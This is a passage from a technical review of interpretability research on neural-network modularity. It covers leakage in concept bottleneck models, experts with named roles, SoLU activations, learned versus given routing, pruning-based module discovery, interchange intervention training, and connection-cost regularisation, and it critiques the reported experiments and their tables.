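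Makonnen and colleagues use a different measure, I(Y; Ĉ | C), the information the scores add about the label once all the true concepts are known. It doesn't count cases where a score only duplicates another concept on the list. They tested it on synthetic data with a known trend in leakage, and the estimates mostly followed the trend. A few estimates were negative, though the true quantity can't be, so small amounts of leakage may be hard to measure.

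Some recent models can predict labels without using the meaning of their concepts. They compute the concept scores by multiplying an image's features f by a matrix A, then compute the label scores by multiplying the result by a matrix B. Since B(Af) = (BA)f, the two steps are equivalent to a single linear classifier. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, got more than 85% accuracy on photographs of 100 kinds of object using random strings of letters as the concepts. Terms from Roman law also worked. Putting a ReLU inside the concept encoder prevents the two matrices from merging, but the scores can still carry extra information.

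### Penalising everything except the concept

In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega argue that leakage follows from the basic design. Training requires each unit to predict its concept but doesn't penalise it for containing anything else, so a unit that encoded the whole image would meet the requirement.

To measure the extra information, they left some relevant features off the concept list. They then calculated how much of the uncertainty about those features the units removed, beyond what the listed concepts already revealed. They also tested a remedy, which adds noise to each unit and a penalty to the loss:

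γ Σ (zⱼ − tⱼ)²

Here zⱼ is the unit's activation, tⱼ is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent, and γ sets the penalty's strength. In the wing example, the penalty would pull both species towards the same value, and the noise would mask a difference of 0.01.

| Dataset | Uncertainty removed, ordinary bottleneck | Uncertainty removed, strong penalty | Accuracy, ordinary bottleneck | Accuracy, strong penalty |
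|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D (rendered shapes) | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| MPI3D (simple objects) | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB (birds) | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |

The ordinary bottleneck on Shapes3D also removed 20.6% of the uncertainty about the object's orientation, which is unrelated to the label. So a bottleneck can keep extra information even when that information doesn't help the model.

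Almudévar and colleagues say the loss of accuracy shouldn't count against their method. Their argument is reasonable for the first two datasets, where the listed concepts reveal little about the answer, so the near-perfect accuracy must have come from other information. But someone who needs accurate answers would still have to find better concepts or accept some leakage. On the photographs, the penalty removed only a small part of the extra information, so even a strong penalty doesn't guarantee units free of it.

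### The case for some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that concept lists are almost always incomplete, so an accurate model needs some other source of information. In his view, designers should control where that information goes instead of trying to remove it. He calls leakage benign if the model's representation meets two conditions:

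- **Sufficiency:** I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C), where X is the input and R is the part of the representation that an intervention leaves alone. R has to supply whatever the input reveals about the label beyond the listed concepts.
- **Localisation:** the part that an intervention changes has to add as much information about the label as the true concept would. Otherwise the model could store a second copy of the concept elsewhere and ignore the user's correction.

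To encourage both, he adds the task loss the model would have if someone had corrected every concept. This trains the label predictor to use corrected concepts together with the remaining information.

He tested this on the bird photographs with only 22 concepts. One model used independent training and had no extra units. The other had 500 extra unlabelled units and used the new loss. The two predicted the concepts about equally well, but the second identified the species correctly 73.3% of the time, against 47.6% for the first. It also benefited more from corrections. Without the new loss, the model with 500 extra units hardly benefited from them.

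Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five largest weights that each model used for each species. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same, about as many as two independently trained models shared. He concludes that the leaky model uses concepts in much the same way. But the comparison leaves out the combined effect of hundreds of smaller weights, and it doesn't explain the 26-point gain in accuracy. A user of the second model can correct its concepts but can't see much of why it gives the answers it does.

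He replies that no model can fully explain its predictions if the list is incomplete. That seems wrong for a hard concept model, whose concept values fully determine its answers, even if many are inaccurate. The better argument for his design is that it puts the extra information in separate units, so the concept scores don't have to encode it. Almudévar and colleagues suggest something similar for future work.

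In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) tested leaky models on pictures of invented robots whose type follows from their body parts by a known rule. They compared an ordinary bottleneck with a concept embedding model, an earlier design led by Espinosa Zarlenga, which represents each concept with a vector instead of a single score. The vector depends on the image and can hold much more information than the concept. The table gives accuracy before and after the researchers corrected every concept the model was unsure of. An ordinary network was 88% accurate.

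| Concept list | Bottleneck, before | Bottleneck, after | Embedding, before | Embedding, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts in the true rule | 84.5% | 92.0% | 84.2% | 89.2% |
| Incomplete list | 77.6% | 85.7% | 85.8% | 87.6% |
| Incomplete list, labelled by software | 71.9% | 53.6% | 84.8% | 84.8% |
| List written by a language model | 72.7% | 64.1% | 85.3% | 85.2% |

With the incomplete list, the embedding model did better both before and after corrections, which supports the case for some leakage. But corrections helped it less, and with the last two lists they didn't help at all.

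For those lists, the bottleneck was a version designed for automatic labels, and giving it correct information made it much less accurate. To find out why, Skirzyński and colleagues rounded the model's own scores to 0 or 1, which left every yes-or-no answer unchanged. Accuracy fell by a similar amount, so the model had been relying on the exact scores, as in the wing example. They saw the same drop on two real datasets.

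### Experts with named roles

Designers can also name larger parts, as AlKhamissi and colleagues did with their logic and social experts. Kim, Babiker and colleagues (2026) studied experts whose roles concern how a model combines several kinds of input in *Does Role Specialization Matter for Explanation Faithfulness in Mixture-of-Experts?* When the inputs are a film's poster and plot summary, one expert should use information found only in the poster, and another should use information found only in the summary. A "redundancy" expert should use information found in both, and a "synergy" expert should use information that emerges only when the two are combined.

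Training enforces these roles by replacing one input with noise. The poster expert's output should change if noise replaces the poster and stay the same if noise replaces the summary. The redundancy expert's output should stay the same in both cases, and the synergy expert's output should change in both.

Kim and colleagues suspected that experts could pass these tests and still contain much the same information. They measured overlap on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means two experts arrange the same examples in the same way. The average was 0.48 for pictures of app screens, 0.43 for hospital records and 0.16 for films. They then added a loss that penalises overlap.

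They tested the model's explanations by masking the parts of the input that each explanation ranked as most important. If an explanation is faithful, this should lower the score for the model's answer much more than masking random parts. The table shows the difference on the app screens, along with the results of a second test that keeps only the important parts. Higher is better in both columns.

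| Training | Masking the important parts | Keeping only the important parts |
|---|---|---|
| No roles, no separation | 16.5 | 13.5 |
| Roles only | 13.2 | 8.8 |
| Separation only | 17.5 | 10.0 |
| Roles and separation | 29.1 | 16.2 |

Naming the roles did not make the explanations more faithful, and may have made them less so. Combining roles with separation gave the best results, with almost no loss of accuracy. However, the 29.1 is an average of three runs with a standard deviation of 11.4. The researchers also chose the strength of the separation loss from 18 settings, partly by how faithful the explanations were on validation data, which gave those models an advantage. The other two datasets showed the same pattern, though the improvement for films was small.

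Faithful explanations don't show that the experts do their named jobs, either. Kim and colleagues tested whether the experts did those jobs, using synthetic data in which they knew which of the four experts should handle each task. An even split would give the right expert 25% of the router's weight. Without separation, the right expert got between 16% and 31%, so the names hardly predicted how the model used the experts. With separation, it got between 27% and 42%, which still leaves most of the weight on the other three. They didn't report ablating any experts.

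### Readable neurons without assigned names

An older approach tried to make neurons readable without deciding what any of them should mean. In *Softmax Linear Units* (2022), Elhage and colleagues changed the activation function in a language model's MLP layers to

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

where the softmax covers all the neurons in the layer. In a layer of four neurons, the values (2, 0, 0, 0) become about (1.42, 0, 0, 0), so a feature with its own neuron keeps 71% of its strength. The values (1, 1, 0, 0) become about (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0), so a feature spread over two neurons keeps only 37%. This gives the network a reason to put each feature on its own neuron.

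People who didn't know which model a neuron came from could quickly find a clear explanation for about 60% of the neurons in the modified models, compared with 35% in ordinary models. The gain was smaller in the largest models.

The new function alone reduced performance. Elhage and colleagues recovered the loss by adding layer normalisation, which subtracts the average of a layer's values and divides by their standard deviation. This turns both the original (1, 1, 0, 0) and the new function's output, (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0), into (1, 1, −1, −1). A spread-out feature could therefore pass through the function at low strength and be amplified again by the normalisation. Elhage and colleagues found evidence that this happened, and concluded that their change made some features easier to read while hiding others. Deleting a neuron because of its readable meaning might also damage features too faint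 to notice there.

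## Tests on tasks whose true division is known

When a module fails a test on real data, the reason is often unclear. If deleting a biology module makes the network worse at chemistry, training may have divided the work badly, or the two subjects may need the same computation. Researchers can avoid this problem by writing the rules that generate the data, as Béna and Goodman did with their digit task. They then know which parts the network should have, and can compare both imposed and discovered modules with those parts.

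### Learned routing and given routing

Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, trained about 20,000 networks on data of this kind. In the simplest version, each example has two random inputs, x₁ and x₂, and a label c that names the rule. The right answer is

y = α_c x₁ + β_c x₂

where each rule has its own α and β. If rule 1 is 2x₁ + x₂ and rule 2 is x₁ − 3x₂, inputs of 1 and 2 give 4 under the first rule and −5 under the second. Other versions used comparable rules for recurrent networks and for attention.

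The tasks had between 2 and 32 rules, and every divided network had as many modules as its task had rules. All the networks received the rule's label. They differed in what determined how much each module contributed to the answer.

| Network | What sets each module's share |
|---|---|
| Undivided | No modules |
| Learned routing | Each module computes its own share from the inputs and the label |
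| Rule-only routing | A learned router that receives only the label |
| Given routing | Each rule always uses its own module and no other |

Mittal and colleagues measured expert collapse and specialisation separately. One of their collapse scores is 1 − R × (share of the least-used module), where R is the number of rules. One of their specialisation scores is 1 − I/log R, where I is the mutual information between rule and module. Zero is the best result on both. The three invented cases below each have four equally common rules.

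| Routing | Collapse | Lack of specialisation |
|---|---|---|
| Each rule has its own module | 0 | 0 |
| Every rule uses all four modules equally | 0 | 1 |
| Two rules share a module and one module is idle | 1 | 0.25 |

The second row is perfectly balanced and completely unspecialised, so a network needs a good score on both measures.

Networks with given routing did best in most of the comparisons and also learned faster. Those with learned routing usually beat the undivided network, but often only by a little. With few rules, the undivided network did about as well as the others and sometimes better. The benefit of given routing grew with the number of rules, while learned routing collapsed more and specialised less.

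The gap between learned and given routing can't come from the architecture, because a network with learned routing could have represented the perfect division. That division also gave the lowest errors, so clean roles didn't conflict with performance, but gradient descent on the task loss didn't find it. Part of the difficulty was identifying what to route by, because performance improved when the router received only the rule's label. But specialisation improved only marginally, so even a router that receives only the relevant information may not learn to give each rule its own module.

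These networks had some disadvantages that designers could remove. They summed their modules' outputs, an arrangement that Jacobs and colleagues abandoned because it lets experts cancel each other's errors. They also had no load-balancing loss. Mittal and colleagues suggest trying one, but balancing the load would not by itself rule out the case in the second row of the table.

*Mixture of Experts Provably Detect and Learn the Latent Cluster Structure* (2025) gives a more favourable theoretical result, proving that gradient training can teach a router to send each cluster of data to experts suited to it. But the proof relies on training in stages. Some experts start out slightly better aligned with one cluster, the router learns to use that difference, and the experts then restart from new random weights with the routing already in place. Mittal and colleagues trained everything at once,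 so the two results are compatible.

In *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers*, Nandakumar, Xiang and colleagues (2026) studied the same question with artificial facts. One task might consist of sentences such as "Paris is in France", and another of sentences such as "Hindi is spoken widely in India". They proved that a one-layer transformer can store each task in its own expert. Each expert needs at most L|T| + N neurons, where L is the maximum length of a sentence template, |T| is the number of templates for that task, and N is a limit on the number of facts. For example, a task with two templates of up to six words and a limit of 100 facts needs at most 112 neurons, however many other tasks the model has.

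This proves that the division exists, but it doesn't show that training will find it. In the experiments, the experts matched the tasks much more clearly when the loss rewarded task-based routing than with standard losses alone. So the gap that Mittal and colleagues found also appears in a small transformer.

### Recovering the parts of Boolean functions

In *Neural Sculpting*, Patil, Michael and Dovrolis (2023) tried to discover a known structure instead of imposing it. They built Boolean functions, whose inputs and outputs are all true or false, from smaller functions. Two smaller functions are input-separable if they use different inputs. A function is reused if several later ones depend on its result.

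They first checked whether ordinary training reproduces these properties. In one task, outputs 1 and 2 depended only on inputs 1 and 2, and outputs 3 and 4 only on inputs 3 and 4. For each input and output, they multiplied the absolute weights along each path between them and added up the products. Networks with one hidden layer had clearly weaker paths between unrelated inputs and outputs than between related ones. Networks with two or three hidden layers did not, at any width tested, although they got every answer right. The measure ignores signs, so it can't detect when strong paths cancel each other. The result therefore shows that strong paths connect unrelated inputs and outputs, but not that the outputs depend on those inputs.

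A network could solve a second task by passing all the information through three units in one layer and two in the next. Ordinary networks instead spread the work over nearly all their units, however wide the layers were.

Patil and colleagues therefore changed the training and then looked for modules in four steps:

1. **Prune units.** Estimate how much the loss would change without each hidden unit, delete the least important ones and retrain. Repeat until accuracy can't recover, then go back and delete fewer at a time.
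2. **Prune connections.** Do the same with the smallest weights.
3. **Cluster.** Within each layer, group units that lead to the same units in later layers.
4. **Merge.** Join clusters in neighbouring layers if nearly all the connections out of one go to the other, and nearly all the connections into the second come from the first. The threshold for Boolean functions was 90%.

The order of the first two steps matters. Pruning only connections separated the unrelated inputs and usually found the two reused units, but missed the three in the layer before. Those three need connections to every input, but pruning connections early probably removes some from every unit before any can take on that role.

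The full method usually recovered the structure of the simple Boolean functions when the network had more layers than the function needed. It also found two completely separate modules in 33 of 36 runs on a task in which a network identifies two handwritten digits placed side by side.

The method did worse when the smaller functions shared more of their inputs, or when fewer outputs reused a function's result. In a harder digit task, the network had to recognise two digits and then compute three Boolean functions of their binary values. The method usually found the three output modules, but shallow networks merged the two digit readers into one. Even in deeper networks, the middle layers often formed a single cluster. Accuracy was about 98%, so a network can perform a modular task well even when this method can't detect the modules from its wiring.

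The correct division of a task can also depend on the network. Patil and colleagues describe one function with five levels, in which the final functions reuse an intermediate result. Networks with fewer levels could still compute it, but only by merging the intermediate and final functions. Both divisions are correct, so even a synthetic task may not have a single true division.

These success rates don't apply to ordinary trained networks, because the pruning helped create the structure that the clustering found. The researchers also used different thresholds for Boolean functions and digits, including 60% instead of 90% for merging. On a task with an unknown structure, nobody could check which threshold was right.

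### Training a network to follow a known program

If designers know the right division, they can train the network to use it. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, do this with interchange intervention training. They write a simple program for the task (the causal model) and assign each of its intermediate values to a group of neurons. Training then uses pairs of inputs, a base and a source:

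1. The network processes the source, and the training program saves the activations of one group.
2. The network processes the base, but with that group's activations replaced by the saved ones.
3. The causal model goes through the same swap, which gives the right answer for the mixed case.
4. Gradient descent trains the network to give that answer.

Their smallest example is a network that outputs "true" only if both of its inputs are 1. It has two hidden neurons, one assigned to each input:

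neuron 1 = 0.45x₁ + 0.05x₂ and neuron 2 = 0.05x₁ + 0.5x₂

The network answers "true" if the values of its two neurons add up to more than 1. It gets all four possible inputs right, but each neuron also carries a little of the other's input. Suppose the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 0). Replacing neuron 1's value with its value from the source should give "true", because the causal model now has a 1 for both inputs. The network instead computes 0.45 + 0.5 = 0.95 and answers "false".

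Over all pairs of inputs and both neurons, 81.25% of swaps gave the right answer. One training step raised this to 100%. The two weights of 0.05 didn't change, so the leakage remained, but the step made the other weights larger and lowered the threshold so that the leakage no longer changed any answers.

A larger test used a grid of four handwritten digits, in which the top-left digit determines which of the other three is the answer. Geiger and colleagues assigned each of the four digits to one quarter of an early layer in an image classifier. During training, certain digits never appeared in certain corners. The table gives accuracy on test images where those digits did appear in those corners.

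| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy after swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 20.6% |
| Also learning to name each digit | 0.0% | 20.5% |
| Swaps within the same corner | 0.1% | 16.9% |
| Swaps between any corners | 93.9% | 94.9% |
| New images made by swapping corners | 90.9% | 92.0% |

In the third row, assigning roles to the four quarters wasn't enough to raise accuracy. It rose only when training also swapped activations between corners, which gave the later layers digits that had never appeared in those positions. Making new images provided similar combinations and worked nearly as well, so most of the gain seems to come from the extra combinations rather than the boundary.

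The training method made a clearer difference with BERT, a language model that Geiger and colleagues fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Training on extra examples gave perfect accuracy on ordinary inputs but low accuracy after swaps. Interchange training gave nearly 100% accuracy on both when the researchers assigned the causal model's intermediate value to layer 6 or later. The model trained on extra examples had learned the task without keeping that value in the assigned place, which ordinary accuracy couldn't reveal.

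On a third task, in which an agent follows written commands on a grid, the method helped less. Even when the method was combined with training to predict the intermediate values, the agent got only 15% of action sequences right for new directions and 26% for new lengths.

### Keeping the rest of the network out

Interchange training swaps only the neurons that have an assigned role, so other neurons can still help to compute the answer. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, found that this happens in small transformers. They added a second loss, which swaps the activations of unassigned parts and trains the network to keep its answer the same. In their 16 main models, adding this loss greatly reduced the influence of the unassigned parts. Those parts can still add a constant to the output, and the loss doesn't control what they do on inputs outside the task.

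The resulting models have known circuits, so Gupta and colleagues used them to test methods for discovering circuits. ACDC, which removes connections one at a time and checks the effect on the output, clearly beat a method that trains a mask over whole components. Edge attribution patching, which estimates each connection's effect from a single gradient, did poorly, but a version that combines gradients from several points came close to ACDC.

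Han and colleagues chose neurons with a similar single-gradient estimate in their study of large language models, so their ablations are stronger evidence than their overlap figures.

Imposing a circuit is also harder than the successful examples suggest. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) applied the strict method to 30 more short programs. One program didn't compile in time, and 21 of the trained transformers failed to reproduce their program's behaviour on new inputs, leaving eight usable models. Better tuning might have fixed some of the failed models, since Gupta and colleagues adjusted the strength of the strict loss for each task. Still, these programs were simple and had a known solution, whereas the designer of a language model would have a complex task and no known solution.

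### Changing goals and costly connections

The oldest evidence on how training pressure affects modules comes from simulated evolution, which makes random changes to a population of networks and copies the ones that perform best. In 2005, Kashtan and Alon compared networks evolved for a fixed goal with networks evolved for goals that changed but kept the same subgoals. For example, a network might first have to report whether an image has an object on both the left and the right, and later whether it has one on either side.

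*Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks*, from Alon's group, summarises the results. Under a fixed goal, even networks that started out modular soon gained connections that made them fitter but less modular. When the goals changed, the networks developed a module for each subgoal, and evolution only had to rewire the connections between modules. But *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills* notes that the effect appears only at certain rates of change and not in every kind of network.

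Modularity does not always decay under a fixed goal either. When Filan and colleagues initialized networks with clusters, ordinary gradient descent left much of that structure in place.

In *The evolutionary origins of modularity* (2013), Clune, Mouret and Lipson obtained modules without changing the goal. They evolved networks to detect whether both halves of an eight-pixel image contained an object. In half of the experiments, selection also favoured networks with shorter connections, though this criterion applied only a quarter of the time. The table shows the results after 25,000 generations.

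| Selection for | Median Q | Left and right inputs in separate modules | Median accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | 0.18 | 0% of runs | 98% |
| Performance and short connections | 0.42 | 56% of runs | 100% |

The modular networks also adapted faster. When the goal changed from "both sides" to "either side", they typically needed 3 generations to reach a perfect score, compared with 65 for the others.

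Clune and colleagues then searched for the best network at each combination of connection cost and modularity. They found networks that performed perfectly at almost every level of modularity, so selection for performance alone did not favor modular ones. Among the networks with the lowest connection costs, however, those that performed perfectly were highly modular. Adding a connection cost also raised Q on an indivisible task, which needed all eight pixels together, though Q stayed lower than on the divisible task.

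The earlier example of two neurons that together carry a and b shows which penalties should help. One neuron can carry a and the other b, or one can carry (a + b)/√2 and the other (a − b)/√2.

| Wiring | Connections | Sum of absolute weights | Sum of squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 4 | 2.83 | 2 |
| Separate | 2 | 2 | 2 |

A penalty on the number of connections or the sum of absolute weights is lower for the separate wiring. The common L2 penalty, which sums squared weights, is the same for both wirings.

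Experiments with gradient descent are consistent with this. *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* trained networks on five arithmetic rules, such as a + b and a². An L1 penalty made the important weights more specialized to single rules. In the last hidden layer, a score for this specialization rose from 0.28 without a penalty to 0.88 with a strong one, while the first layer stayed largely shared. An L2 penalty of the same strength separated the rules much less. Part of the pattern comes from the design, because giving each rule its own outputs makes late layers easier to divide.

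Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, used noise instead of a penalty. Their networks learned four unrelated functions, each with its own input and output. Noise of constant size, which they show has the same effect as an L2 penalty in a simple case, left the wiring mixed. Noise that grew with a neuron's activity produced four modules. Stronger noise separated the modules more cleanly but raised the error, at least in small networks. The number of training examples the method needs also grows exponentially with the number of independent parts.

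*Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) applied a connection cost to agents that learn by trial and error. The networks formed separate modules for horizontal and vertical movement. When the researchers kept raising the cost, performance eventually collapsed.

### From small tasks to language models

The effect of a connection cost carries over at least partly to transformers. The arithmetic rules also separated in a two-layer transformer, though less evenly. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) found that limiting the number of non-zero weights in small language models made the circuits for simple tasks about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models with a similar loss. Ablating those circuits severely damaged performance on the tasks. This is good evidence that sparse wiring makes abilities easier to locate, but it doesn't show that sparse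 wiring produces separate modules for whole subjects.

Knowing how a task divides isn't enough to predict how a transformer will solve it. In *Distinct Computations Emerge From Compositional Curricula in In-Context Learning*, Lee, Lampinen and colleagues (2025) built a task from two simpler exponential functions. Some models saw examples of the simpler functions in the prompt before the full task, while others saw only the full task. The first group could solve new combinations without seeing examples of those combinations, and the models' strategies varied with the order and kind of examples.

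Success on new combinations is also weak evidence of modules. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) tested transformers on sequences of known operations and concluded that many earlier successes may be artefacts of benchmark design.

The size of the benefit from given routing is the result least likely to carry over to language models. In Mittal and colleagues' tasks, the rules shared no computation and the number of modules matched the number of rules. Neither is likely to be true of the subjects a language model learns. Their more modest finding, that training can miss a division even when it would improve performance, depends on fewer assumptions, but it is hard to test in a large model because nobody can build the perfectly routed version for comparison.

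The inputs differ too. In Mittal and colleagues' data, the numbers look the same under every rule and only a label identifies the rule, whereas French text and computer code look different from the first word. *Pre-carved Niches* (2026) tracked how task divisions formed early in a language model's training and found that the architecture and the input statistics had largely shaped them before learning began, and that training then amplified them. A language model may therefore separate French from code more easily than these small networks separated their rules.
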